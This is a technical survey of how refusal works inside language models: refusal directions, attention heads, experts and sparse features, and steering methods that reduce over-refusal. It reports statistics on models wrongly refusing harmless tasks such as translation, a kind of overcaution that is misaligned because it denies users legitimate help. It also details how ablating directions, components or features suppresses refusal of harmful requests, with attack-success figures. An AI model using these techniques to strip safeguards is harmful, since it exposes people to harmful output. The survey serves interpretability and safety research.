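Different directions can have the same effect on refusal. Suppose, as a simplified example, that activations have two entries, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first entry exceeds 2. The second entry affects only the wording. The directions *a* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine similarity of −0.28. If a harmless request starts at (0, 0), adding 5*a* moves it to (3, 4), and adding 5*b* moves it to (3, −4). The model refuses in both cases but words the refusals differently.

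Ablation works differently because it has no adjustable strength. If a harmful request starts at (4, 0), ablating *a* moves it to (2.56, −1.92), and the model still refuses. In this example, ablating a direction removes only a share *c*² of the first entry, where *c* is the direction's cosine similarity with that entry's axis. For *a*, *c* is 0.6, so the share is 36%. Adding enough of a direction that is only partly aligned with the control can therefore cause refusal, even if ablating that direction does not stop it. Joad and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma, although real models are nonlinear and their later layers may not depend on a single number.

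Different directions did produce different styles of refusal. Joad and colleagues steered models on 25 harmful prompts and had a language model classify the reason given in each refusal. In Gemma, every refusal cited the model's limits when steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and every refusal cited harm when steered with the general safety direction. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated the request as unclear. One steered model, asked how to steal from an old woman, replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. The effect was weaker in Llama, where even the direction for treating the model as a person mostly produced refusals about safety.

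*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety reasons. Adding either direction generally increased refusal, most strongly in Llama, and which direction was added affected the reason the model gave. Joad and colleagues attribute the pattern to a core of sparse features shared by all the categories and others specific to a style or subject.

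### Reasoning as a second route

In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse can also depend on text the model has already written. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused. They steered the model away from refusal with one difference-in-means direction and varied what happened to its chain of thought.

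| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Removing the original reasoning made steering more effective, so that reasoning supported refusal. The last row shows that reasoning written under steering could change the outcome even after steering stopped. Refusal in this model therefore depended on both activations and the written text.

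A single direction reached 94% when it could also influence the reasoning, so the timing of the steering mattered more than the number of directions. The experiment therefore does not show that refusal in the model has many directions. It covers one model, and Yang and colleagues did not test which parts of the reasoning caused the effect. They noticed that steered reasoning tended to leave out ethical objections, but did not check every example.

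### Size, reasoning or method

Model size alone cannot explain why one direction is enough to suppress refusal in some models but not others, because Arditi and colleagues did so with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Size is consistent with two other results. In Qwen3, a single direction became much less effective between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found one direction sufficient, but they tested only models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

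Reasoning alone cannot explain why one direction sometimes fails to suppress refusal either. The Qwen3 experiment edited the weights, so the models wrote their reasoning under the edit, which was the most favourable condition for Yang and colleagues. One direction still failed in the 8B model, though it worked in the 1.7B model, which also reasons. Model size and reasoning might combine if larger models are better at recognising harm again as they reason, but nobody has tested this.

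Differences in method explain more of the conflict. In Gemma 2 9B, one way of estimating a single direction gave 39% attack success and another gave 92%. Young also points out that a multi-dimensional representation would not prove that several directions must be removed. According to Young, an edit might also fail because later layers partly compensate for a removed component, or because part of an ablated direction still reaches the residual stream in some architectures. Method probably accounts for most of the disagreement about models of up to about 9 billion parameters, but the failure in the larger Qwen3 models remains unexplained.

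To settle whether refusal lies along one direction or many, researchers could use a model family that comes in several sizes and allows reasoning to be switched off, such as Qwen3. At each size, with reasoning on and off, they would search for the best single direction and the best sets of three and five directions, giving each search the same budget. They would repeat the searches using harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones by topic, and again using ordinary harmless prompts. As a control, they would remove random subspaces of the same dimensions. They would then measure refusals, coherence and general ability on new prompts.

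If size is the cause, the best single direction should fail in the larger models whether or not they reason. If reasoning is the cause, it should fail only when reasoning is switched on. If the earlier failures came from poor estimates, a well-optimised single direction should work in every case. If even five well-optimised directions fail, as happened in Qwen3 14B, refusal in that model probably doesn't depend on any small, fixed set of directions.

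## Tracing refusal to attention heads, experts and sparse features

Every component of a model adds its output to the residual stream, so finding the refusal direction there doesn't show which components write it. Researchers therefore look for the parts of the network that determine whether the model refuses or answers. They search at several levels of detail: whole attention and MLP blocks, the heads inside an attention block, the experts that replace the MLP in some models, single neurons, and the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an activation.

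The usual test is to disable a part of the model and see whether refusals stop. If they stop, the model needed that part to refuse. If they continue, the part may play no role, or the rest of the network may compensate for its loss.

### Attention and MLP blocks

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied which blocks write the refusal direction in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the point in the residual stream where removing the difference-in-means direction worked best. Between 27 and 39 components come before that point, counting the token embedding table and the attention and MLP blocks of each earlier layer. They removed the direction from the outputs of individual components before those outputs joined the stream, rather than from the stream itself.

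They wanted a small set of components for which this would have the same effect. With 39 components there are about 550 billion possible sets, too many to test, so they started with all the components and eliminated them one at a time, leaving each eliminated component's output unedited. In the first stage, they repeatedly eliminated the component that contributed least to reducing harmful activations along the direction, as long as the set kept 95% of the original reduction. In the second stage, they tested the model's replies and made whichever elimination lowered attack success least, stopping when any further elimination would have lowered it by more than five percentage points. The table shows the remaining sets' attack success on new prompts, as a percentage of the attack success from removing the direction at the single chosen point.

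| Model | Blocks kept | Share of upstream components | Effect of editing these blocks | Effect of editing all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 attention, 8 MLP | 48% | 88% | 2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 2 attention, 9 MLP | 38% | 97% | 3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 attention, 8 MLP | 29% | 101% | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 attention, 7 MLP | 28% | 91% | 35% |

The last column gives the result of a complement test, in which Siu and colleagues edited every component outside the selected set. This had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi, so the selected blocks could sustain refusal by themselves. In Qwen, it had about a third of the full effect.

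The results fit a sum with a threshold better than Siu and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen and Mistral encode refusal more redundantly. If either group of components could fully replace the other, editing only one group would leave refusals in place. Suppose instead that a model refuses when its components together write at least 5 units along the direction, and the selected blocks write 4 while the others write 2. Editing either group brings the total below 5, so refusal depends on both.

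The term "sparse" overstates how small these sets are. The weight study that Young cites located safety in about 3% of a model's parameters, whereas these sets contain up to 48% of the components. A block is also a large unit, and a few heads or neurons within it may produce most of its effect. Siu and colleagues claim that their sets are sufficient, but not that they are the smallest possible. "Localised" would be a better word for Gemma and Phi, because the other blocks contribute so little, but refusal in Qwen is only partly localised.

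The size of the sets depends on the stopping rules and ranged from 20% to 56% of components across five settings. Siu and colleagues' figures show that the loosest rule for the first stage lowered attack success by 13 to 20 points in three of the models, which contradicts their report that it stayed within about five points of the main result in every setting. Membership was fairly stable when they broke ties at random, with 8 to 12 components appearing in every run for a given model and 3 to 9 others appearing in only some runs.

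The largest single contributions to the refusal direction came from attention blocks, which responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. MLP blocks generally made smaller contributions for both kinds of request. This suggests that attention does more than MLP blocks to determine which requests the model refuses.

Editing fewer blocks can also do less damage. In Phi-4 Mini, removing the direction from all upstream components lowered the MMLU score by 22 points and the GSM8K score by 28. Editing only the selected blocks, and only about half of the entries in their output vectors, lowered each score by 2 points or less. The other three models' scores fell only slightly under either edit.

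The direction is hardly sparser than chance, although Siu and colleagues describe the use of half its entries as a second kind of sparsity. The largest 51% to 54% of its entries account for 95% of its squared length, and editing only these kept most of the effect. But in a long vector with entries drawn at random from a bell curve, the largest 55% would account for the same share. Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence of sparsity, because their steering vectors kept most of their effect on refusal after the researchers set 85% to 96% of the entries to zero.

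Cheng and colleagues also computed refusal vectors in three ways for the same layer of a model and compared their effects after they enter the residual stream. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they worked through largely the same connections between later components. The connections found for one vector reproduced most of the effect of another, while a random set of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

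### Attention heads and the refusal cliff

Each head in an attention block draws on earlier tokens separately and adds its own vector to the residual stream. Yin and colleagues found their "refusal suppression heads", which push activations away from refusal, while investigating why some reasoning models answer harmful requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of refusal from an activation *h*:

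$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on 256 examples. They then applied the probe to each token as the models reasoned about harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the score rose, levelled off at about the height seen in safer models, and fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the reply. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models showed little or no fall.

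The cliff occurs at the markers that close the chain of thought, which are the same for every request. Attention is the only way for information from earlier tokens to reach these positions, so Yin and colleagues examined the heads there. They took the vector $o_k$ that head *k* adds to the residual stream and passed it through the probe by itself:

$$s_k=w\cdot o_k+b$$

A low score means that the head pushes the model away from refusal. Only a small fraction of heads had strongly negative scores. Two unmodified models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to about 32% of JailbreakBench requests. Switching off the lowest-scoring 3% of heads brought that rate below 10%, but switching off many more risked making the output collapse.

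The effect of removing these heads is clearer than the meaning of the cliff. In the probe's training data, every refusal answered a harmful request, and every other reply came from an ordinary conversation. Zhao and colleagues had found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so the probe may have learned to detect a harmful subject instead of a coming refusal. If so, the high scores during reasoning, which last until the final few tokens, would show only that the model's activations mark the request as harmful, not that the model is about to refuse.

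The cliff was still useful for choosing training data. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the two distilled models on the 700 safety examples with the largest falls in score. The share of harmful answers on JailbreakBench dropped to 5% and 3%, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full set of about 40,000 examples.

Most attention heads matter little by themselves. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites work on BERT, an early language model, in which researchers could remove 70% to 90% of the heads with minimal loss of performance. Some heads with easily interpreted attention patterns were also dispensable in a translation model. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) switched off up to 20 "safety heads" in each of three models, choosing the heads that attended most to the system prompt. Each model had initially refused 39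 to 50 requests, and at most one refusal per model became an answer.

The two experiments on refusal selected heads in different ways. Yin and colleagues selected heads by what each one wrote to the residual stream, which is closer to its effect on the reply than where it directs attention. The researchers also removed heads that opposed refusal. If a model instead loses heads that support refusal, it may have others that do the same job.

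### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer typically has a set of MLPs, called experts, in place of a single one. A small network called the router assigns each expert a probability for each token, and only the few experts with the highest probabilities process that token. If $p_e$ is the probability for expert *e* and $E_e(x)$ is its output, the block adds

$$y=\sum_{e\in\text{top-}k}p_e\,E_e(x)$$

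to the residual stream, where *k* is the number of experts used. Some researchers have looked for "safety experts" by counting which experts the router selects more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested whether these experts are the ones that matter for refusal in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. They made the router send every token through each expert in turn, so that even rarely used experts produced enough outputs to measure. For each expert, they calculated a vector, the difference between its mean outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. They then subtracted one expert's vector while the model ran and compared the result with subtracting the usual difference-in-means vector for the whole layer.

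A single expert's vector achieved on average 78% of the whole-layer vector's attack success when the expert could come from any layer, but only 54% when it had to come from the layer where whole-layer steering worked best. The best layer for whole-layer steering therefore doesn't necessarily contain the best expert.

Both averages are somewhat inflated because they include harmful answers that the models gave without steering. With no system prompt, Mixtral already answered 46% of the harmful requests. Steering with one expert from the fixed layer left the rate at about 45%, yet this counts as 49% of the whole-layer result. Subtracting the unsteered rates lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%.

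Safety instructions in the system prompt made experts from the fixed layer less effective in GPT-OSS and Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusal may have two routes, one through experts, which store what the model learned in training, and one through attention, which carries instructions from the prompt. They did not test attention separately, but Siu and colleagues found that attention blocks respond most to the difference between harmful and harmless requests, which is compatible with such a role.

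Routing statistics did not reliably predict which experts would raise attack success. Marbut and colleagues compared experts that the router favoured for one kind of prompt with experts chosen at random from the rest. The favoured experts gave significantly higher attack success only in GPT-OSS, where they averaged 32% without a system prompt and the random experts averaged 12%. The two groups did not differ significantly in OLMoE. In Mixtral, the random experts did better when the system prompt included safety instructions.

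One reason may be that the statistics counted only the router's first choice. GPT-OSS uses four experts for each token, and the first has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Another reason might be that the router favours experts that detect harmful content, while other experts produce the refusal. In either case, an expert's frequent use on harmful prompts does not show that it causes refusal.

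### From neurons to features

An MLP or expert consists of many neurons, each of which computes a single number from the incoming vector. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so examining individual neurons may not isolate a specific function. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, which makes the features hard to separate.

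Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to do this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*(*x*), and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

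The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each feature *j* has a direction $d_j$, which is a column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given activation. For one small Qwen3 model, He and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, of which about 80 or 160 were meant to be active at a time.

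To switch off a set of features *S*, a researcher subtracts what they contribute to the activation:

$$\tilde x=x-\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j$$

For example, suppose *x* = (3.1, 2.0), and the autoencoder represents it as 2 units of a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) plus 1.8 units of another with direction (1, 0). These sum to (3.0, 1.6), leaving an error of (0.1, 0.4). Switching off the first feature subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from *x* and leaves (1.9, 0.4), which still includes the error. Directional ablation would remove everything along (0.6, 0.8), including the part that comes from the second feature. Switching off a feature is therefore a narrower change, if the autoencoder has separated the features correctly.

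*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares 13 autoencoders for the same layer of a model. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality, the number of active features and the accuracy of the reconstructed activations, did not reliably predict how well steering with it would balance safety against usefulness.

### A shared core of refusal features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why directions for different kinds of refusal had similar effects when added. For each of their 11 categories, they scored each feature by how often it was active just before the reply on prompts the model refused, minus how often it was active there on harmless prompts the model answered. A feature active on 45 of 50 refused prompts and 5 of 50 answered ones would score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. They averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features for each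 category and added the result during generation. This increased refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, as the ordinary refusal directions had. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

A small core of features, including ones for harmful requests and prohibited content, ranked highly in all 11 categories. Many others, such as those for harassment or for tasks that a text model cannot perform, appeared in only one or a few. This fits the earlier finding that the choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused.

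The labels are less certain than the overlap. A language model wrote them after reading examples, and it labeled some shared features as about harm when the examples came from one benchmark and as about the model's abilities when they came from another. The scores also can't distinguish a feature that makes the model decline from one that only detects harmful content, since both could score equally high.

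### The cost of steering with features

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested whether intervening on a few features in Phi-3 Mini would leave the rest of the model's behaviour largely intact. They examined the features active while the model refused a harmful request and identified a few that affected refusal. Holding such features at a high value made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, including multi-turn jailbreak attempts.

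Holding the feature at a fixed value also lowered scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning, and higher values lowered them further. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark replies, so the drop came from worse answers rather than declined questions. They saw the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B.

He and colleagues added the direction of a single feature to Qwen3 4B and measured refusal by matching phrases. On XSTest, this raised refusal of unsafe requests from 68.5% to 95%, but also raised refusal of safe ones from 3.2% to 51.6%. Adding a random feature instead reduced refusal of unsafe requests to 2.3%, and they concluded that random steering disrupts the model's behaviour indiscriminately.

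*Look Before You Steer* (2026) suggests why steering with one feature has wider effects. Features often have neighbours that point in similar directions, so adding one feature partly adds the others. If those neighbours also promote refusal, it takes less steering to make the model refuse than it would with a more isolated feature.

### Dormant features

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, switching features off to stop refusals. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they selected the features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, adding more until switching them all off made the model answer. They then discarded features that had little effect on the probability that the reply would begin with "I", a common first word of refusals.

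This left 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma across all the prompts. Switching off the relevant ones made Llama answer 70% of the prompts, but Gemma only 33%. As a control, Prakash and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen active features for each prompt, which produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma. The selected features clearly matter, but in Gemma they capture much less of the mechanism than the refusal direction does. Siu and colleagues got harmful answers to 83% of a different set of prompts by removing that direction from all upstream components of the same model.

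Many of the selected features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on prompts where they supposedly mattered. Switching off an inactive feature subtracts nothing, so Prakash and colleagues repeated the test without switching these features off. The number of prompts answered fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The most likely explanation is that some features become active only when others are switched off, and then help restore the refusal. Researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

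In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active at template tokens rather than in the request, nearly always at the marker that opens the text. Automatic descriptions linked about 31% of them to punctuation or programming, and only some to harm. It isn't clear how activity at that marker supports refusal.

Other features work together without acting as backups. Prakash and colleagues found a further group in Llama using a statistical model of interactions between pairs of features. Switching off this group alone made the model answer 330 of the 372 prompts. It also turned off 12% of the active features in the original group and weakened the rest by 81% on average, so the new features probably help activate the original ones. Switching off the corresponding group in Gemma made the model answer only eight prompts, which suggests that Gemma's mechanism is more diffuse.

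Testing components one at a time can be misleading, because a feature or head may contribute to refusal yet have no visible effect when removed alone if others compensate for it. Even in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, leaving any single component out of the full edit made almost no difference at first. The important ones became apparent only after the researchers had eliminated many others.

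The features also depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A list of refusal features is therefore specific to one autoencoder as well as one model, and researchers would need to repeat the search with several autoencoders to find out which features are stable. When three people assigned Llama's refusal features to categories of harm, their majority labels matched the categories of the activating prompts in only 13% of cases.

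## Reducing refusals of harmless requests

Most work on refusal directions and components targets refusals of harmful requests. Correcting over-refusal requires a narrower change that gets the model to answer the harmless requests it used to refuse while still refusing harmful ones. This is difficult because both kinds of refusal come from the same training and share part of the same mechanism.

### Why safety training produces over-refusal

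Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *SafeConstellations*, gave chat models ordinary text tasks with sensitive-looking content. One task was to translate "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, into Spanish. Llama 3.1 8B refused 46.7% of the translation requests in the test set. Such a model could refuse to classify a customer review that calls a product "killer good", or to translate a historical document about a war.

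The harmful and ordinary requests used in safety training differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in harm, so a model can learn to refuse requests partly because they contain violent verbs or sensitive topics. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in Llama 2 7B, where the activations for harmless requests that sounded dangerous lay between those for ordinary requests and those for harmful ones.

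In a simplified picture, a language model refuses a request when its activation extends past a threshold along the refusal direction. Suppose three harmless requests have values of 1, 2 and 6 along that direction, and three harmful ones have values of 5, 8 and 9. A threshold of 4 blocks every harmful request but also the harmless one at 6. Raising the threshold to 7 lets that request through, along with the harmful one at 5. If the model relies on this value alone, no threshold separates the two groups. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe the same trade-off in defences against jailbreaks, which often improve safety but cause severe over-refusal.

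Extra caution can reduce answers to harmless requests far more than answers to harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, gave Llama 3 8B the default system prompt from Llama 2, which contains lengthy safety instructions. The share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 3.1% to 1.5%. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen because models often refuse them, the share it answered fell from 27.3% to 0.7%.

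Ambiguity is another cause. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many requests have both a safe and an unsafe reading, and a model that can only answer or refuse must act on one of them. Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models on about 1,100 such prompts. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Llama 3.2 1B complied more often than Llama 3.1 405B (78% against 56%), so training choices probably matter more than size. The models date from early 2025. The rates don't describe ordinary use, because the test included only prompts that at least one of four models had refused. Eight models that refused 41% of these prompts on average refused 6% of a sample from OR-Bench.

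Whether a model refuses also depends on what it is asked to do with a text. Maskey and colleagues tested twelve kinds of task on sensitive texts and found that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly refused 37% of translations, 28% of sentiment analyses and 24% of requests for keywords, but fewer than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle the words. Alarming vocabulary alone can't easily explain these differences.

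### Why removing the refusal direction is a poor correction

In their main experiment, Maskey and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks: translation, sentiment analysis, answering questions from a supplied document, decryption and rephrasing. The texts ranged from everyday instructions to harmful ones. They counted a refusal of any of the first four tasks as over-refusal, even if the text was harmful, because the task was legitimate. They did not count refusals to rephrase, because making a harmful text more persuasive can itself do harm. Only translation and sentiment analysis produced over-refusals, with 28 and 20 respectively.

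They computed two difference-in-means directions at each layer:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless, answered}},\qquad v=\mu_{\text{harmless, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}$$

Each μ is the mean activation of one group of requests. Steering away from the global refusal direction *r* cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The over-refusal direction *v* only partly overlapped with *r* (cosine similarity of 0.41 in the middle layers) and varied from task to task. When directions were computed separately for each task, a single direction accounted for 79.7% of the harmful-refusal set but only 46.9% of the over-refusal set.

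The activations suggest why. In the middle layers, they grouped mainly by task, and those for over-refused requests stayed inside their task's group, a short distance from those for requests the model answered. When the model mistakenly refused to translate something, its activations were therefore more like those for a successful translation than those for a refusal to help with a crime.

A simplified two-dimensional example shows how global removal affects each kind of refusal. Suppose the answered requests are at the origin, *r* points along the first axis, and *v* points along (0.41, 0.91). A harmful request lies 5 units away along *r*, at (5, 0), so setting its first coordinate to zero moves it to the origin. An over-refused request lies 5 units away along *v*, at about (2.05, 4.56). Setting its first coordinate to zero moves it to (0, 4.56), which is still 91% as far from the origin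 as before.

The measured difference was smaller but in the same direction. Global removal cut refusals of harmless requests from 55% to 25% and refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. These are relative drops of about 55% and 69%, so safety fell more than helpfulness rose.

Maskey and colleagues also looked for attention heads responsible for over-refusal by copying one head's output from a request the model answered into one it refused. The most influential heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. The decision to refuse seems to be spread over many components, which makes the residual stream a better place to intervene than any single head.

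### Steering that depends on the task

For comparison, they applied the method from *SafeConstellations*, which steers the model only when it recognises a harmless task. In preparation, researchers run the model on labelled examples of each task *t* and store two averages per layer, $c_t^{\text{ans}}$ for requests it answered and $c_t^{\text{ref}}$ for requests it wrongly refused. When a new request arrives, the method compares its activations with the stored averages. If they clearly match a task on the developer's list of harmless ones, it shifts the activation *h* in a few layers:

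$$\tilde h=h+\lambda\,\frac{c_t^{\text{ans}}-c_t^{\text{ref}}}{\lVert c_t^{\text{ans}}-c_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

The strength λ is greater when the activation lies closer to the refused examples. If no listed task matches, the model runs as usual.

On 270 test requests, this method cut over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B from 17.8% to 4.8%. The rate fell from 46.7% to 8.9% on translation and from 36.4% to 18.2% on sentiment analysis. The MMLU score did not change. Strong steering applied regardless of task reduced over-refusal to 7.0%, but it lowered the MMLU score by three points and made some replies garbled or repetitive.

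In Maskey and colleagues' comparison, task-dependent steering reduced over-refusal from 55% to 0%, but it also cut refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 30%. This is a better trade-off than global removal offers, yet more than half of the justified refusals still disappeared. Since the method is meant to leave unrecognised requests alone, it presumably misclassified many harmful requests as harmless tasks.

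The two kinds of refusal are also much less distinct in other models. One direction accounted for 74.6% of the over-refusal directions in Qwen2.5 7B and 67.3% in Gemma 3 4B, only 4 to 6 points below the figures for harmful refusals. In the comparison across models, the similarity between the two average directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. Because the directions overlap so much, a correction aimed at over-refusal will probably weaken justified refusals too, unless it first removes what the two directions share.

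### A vector for mistaken refusals

Wang and colleagues remove that shared part. They took 128 OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the model tended to refuse and subtracted the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on these. This gave a false-refusal vector *w*. Ablating *w* directly made Llama 2 7B answer all the OR-Bench-Hard test prompts, but also nearly half of the harmful ones. They therefore subtracted from *w* its component along the ordinary refusal direction $\hat r$ before using it:

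$$w'=w-\lambda\,\hat r(\hat r\cdot w)$$

With λ = 1, *w*′ is perpendicular to $\hat r$. In the two-axis example, *w*′ would point along the second axis. Ablating it would move the over-refused request from (2.05, 4.56) to (2.05, 0) and leave the harmful request at (5, 0). A threshold of 3 on the first axis would then separate them.

| Change to Llama 2 7B | OR-Bench-Hard requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
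|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary refusal vector ablated | 100% | 93.0% |
| False-refusal vector ablated | 100% | 46.1% |
| Separated false-refusal vector ablated | 65.6% | 3.1% |

The last row shows a large gain for a small loss, although the size of the loss depends on how refusals are detected. The table counts them by matching phrases. When Wang and colleagues used WildGuard instead, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, or from about 2 to 7 of the 128 prompts. Larger Llama 2 models improved less. The 70-billion-parameter version answered 30.5% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, up from 4.7%.

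Lowering λ leaves more of the shared component in *w*′, so the model refuses less often. Wang and colleagues suggest doing this for borderline requests, such as how to cut the head off a fish, which a cautious model may answer with a warning instead of instructions. The edit can be made directly in the weights, so it adds no computing time.

The effect of a vector computed once depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it. Dabas and colleagues tested the method with false-refusal vectors from two benchmarks. Average compliance with harmless requests was 86.4% with the vector from OR-Bench and 63.9% with the one from OKTest, another collection of harmless prompts with alarming words.

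### Adding a single sparse feature

In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, Deng, Nie and colleagues also change the model with one vector, but they take it from a sparse autoencoder. They added the directions of individual features to the model's activations and measured how often the model gave harmful help and how often it refused harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, features for political content or blame tended to trigger refusals, while features for emoji, symbols and non-English characters led to harmful answers. A few features, which Deng and colleagues call "safe compliance" features, gave low rates of both errors. Their correction adds one of these without switching off any refusal feature.

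According to *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, one feature is enough to reduce over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, and it works better than earlier vectors computed from whole activations. Why it works is less clear, because the safe-compliance features relate to sentence structure, which has no obvious connection with harm. Choosing features by their results can also select ones that did well by chance. He et al. had found that adding a random feature to Qwen3 4B nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, so a method like this needs to be compared with random features and tested on new prompts.

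### A learned energy function

In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) train a small separate network to calculate a correction for each activation, whereas a fixed vector pushes every activation the same way. They first collect activations from the chat model's replies and sort them into two groups. The good group comes from answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones, and the bad group from refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones.

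The network gives each activation *h* a score *E*(*h*), called its energy. Training compares a good activation $h^+$ with *N* bad ones and minimises

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{-E(h^+)/\tau}}{e^{-E(h^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-E(h_i^-)/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly differences in energy count. With one bad activation and τ = 1, the loss is 0.69 if both energies are equal. It falls to 0.13 if the good activation has energy 0 and the bad one has energy 2. Training therefore lowers the energy of good activations relative to bad ones.

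While the chat model writes its reply, the method moves each activation a small step towards lower energy:

$$h'=h-\eta\,\nabla E(h)$$

The gradient ∇*E* points in the direction of fastest energy increase, and η sets the step size. Because the gradient depends on *h*, the method can push a mistaken refusal towards an answer and a harmful answer towards a refusal. The activation barely moves where the energy is nearly flat.

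The energy method raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 57.3% to 82.6%, and lowered the share of harmful requests it answered from 10.7% to 9.4%. The model's MMLU score stayed at 68.1%, and the average time per prompt rose from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds. When Jiang and colleagues applied the separated false-refusal vector to the same model, it answered 76.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests and 14.6% of the harmful ones. The energy method helped Qwen3 14B less because there was less to correct, raising its compliance on OR-Bench-Hard from 81.1% to 84.8%.

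These results are plausible because Zhao and colleagues had found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a network can combine the two signals to recognise a mistaken refusal. But the training labels are crude. Jiang and colleagues sort replies by matching refusal phrases and give every activation in a reply the same label, so an answer that opens with an apology can be mislabelled as a refusal.

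### Fine-tuning on over-refused requests

Fine-tuning can build a correction into the weights. Dabas and colleagues designed their method, ACTOR, to move each request's activation only as far as necessary. In their simplified model, a request with activation *a* is refused if *R*·*a* exceeds a threshold *d*, where *R* is the difference-in-means refusal vector. The smallest shift that brings the activation back to the threshold is

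$$\Delta=\frac{d-R\cdot a}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R$$

For example, let *R* = (2, 0), *d* = 6 and *a* = (4, 1). Then *R*·*a* is 8, which is 2 too high, and the shift is (−1, 0). The new activation (3, 1) lies on the threshold.

Real models have no known threshold, so Dabas and colleagues searched for the smallest shift that made Llama 2 7B answer each over-refused request. Requests with a larger component along *R* tended to need a larger shift, with a correlation of 0.63. ACTOR therefore uses that component in place of the search, which takes more computation. Its training target is the original activation minus a fixed fraction of the component for harmless requests, and plus that fraction for harmful ones. When the researchers moved every activation by the same amount, the fine-tuned model produced nonsense.

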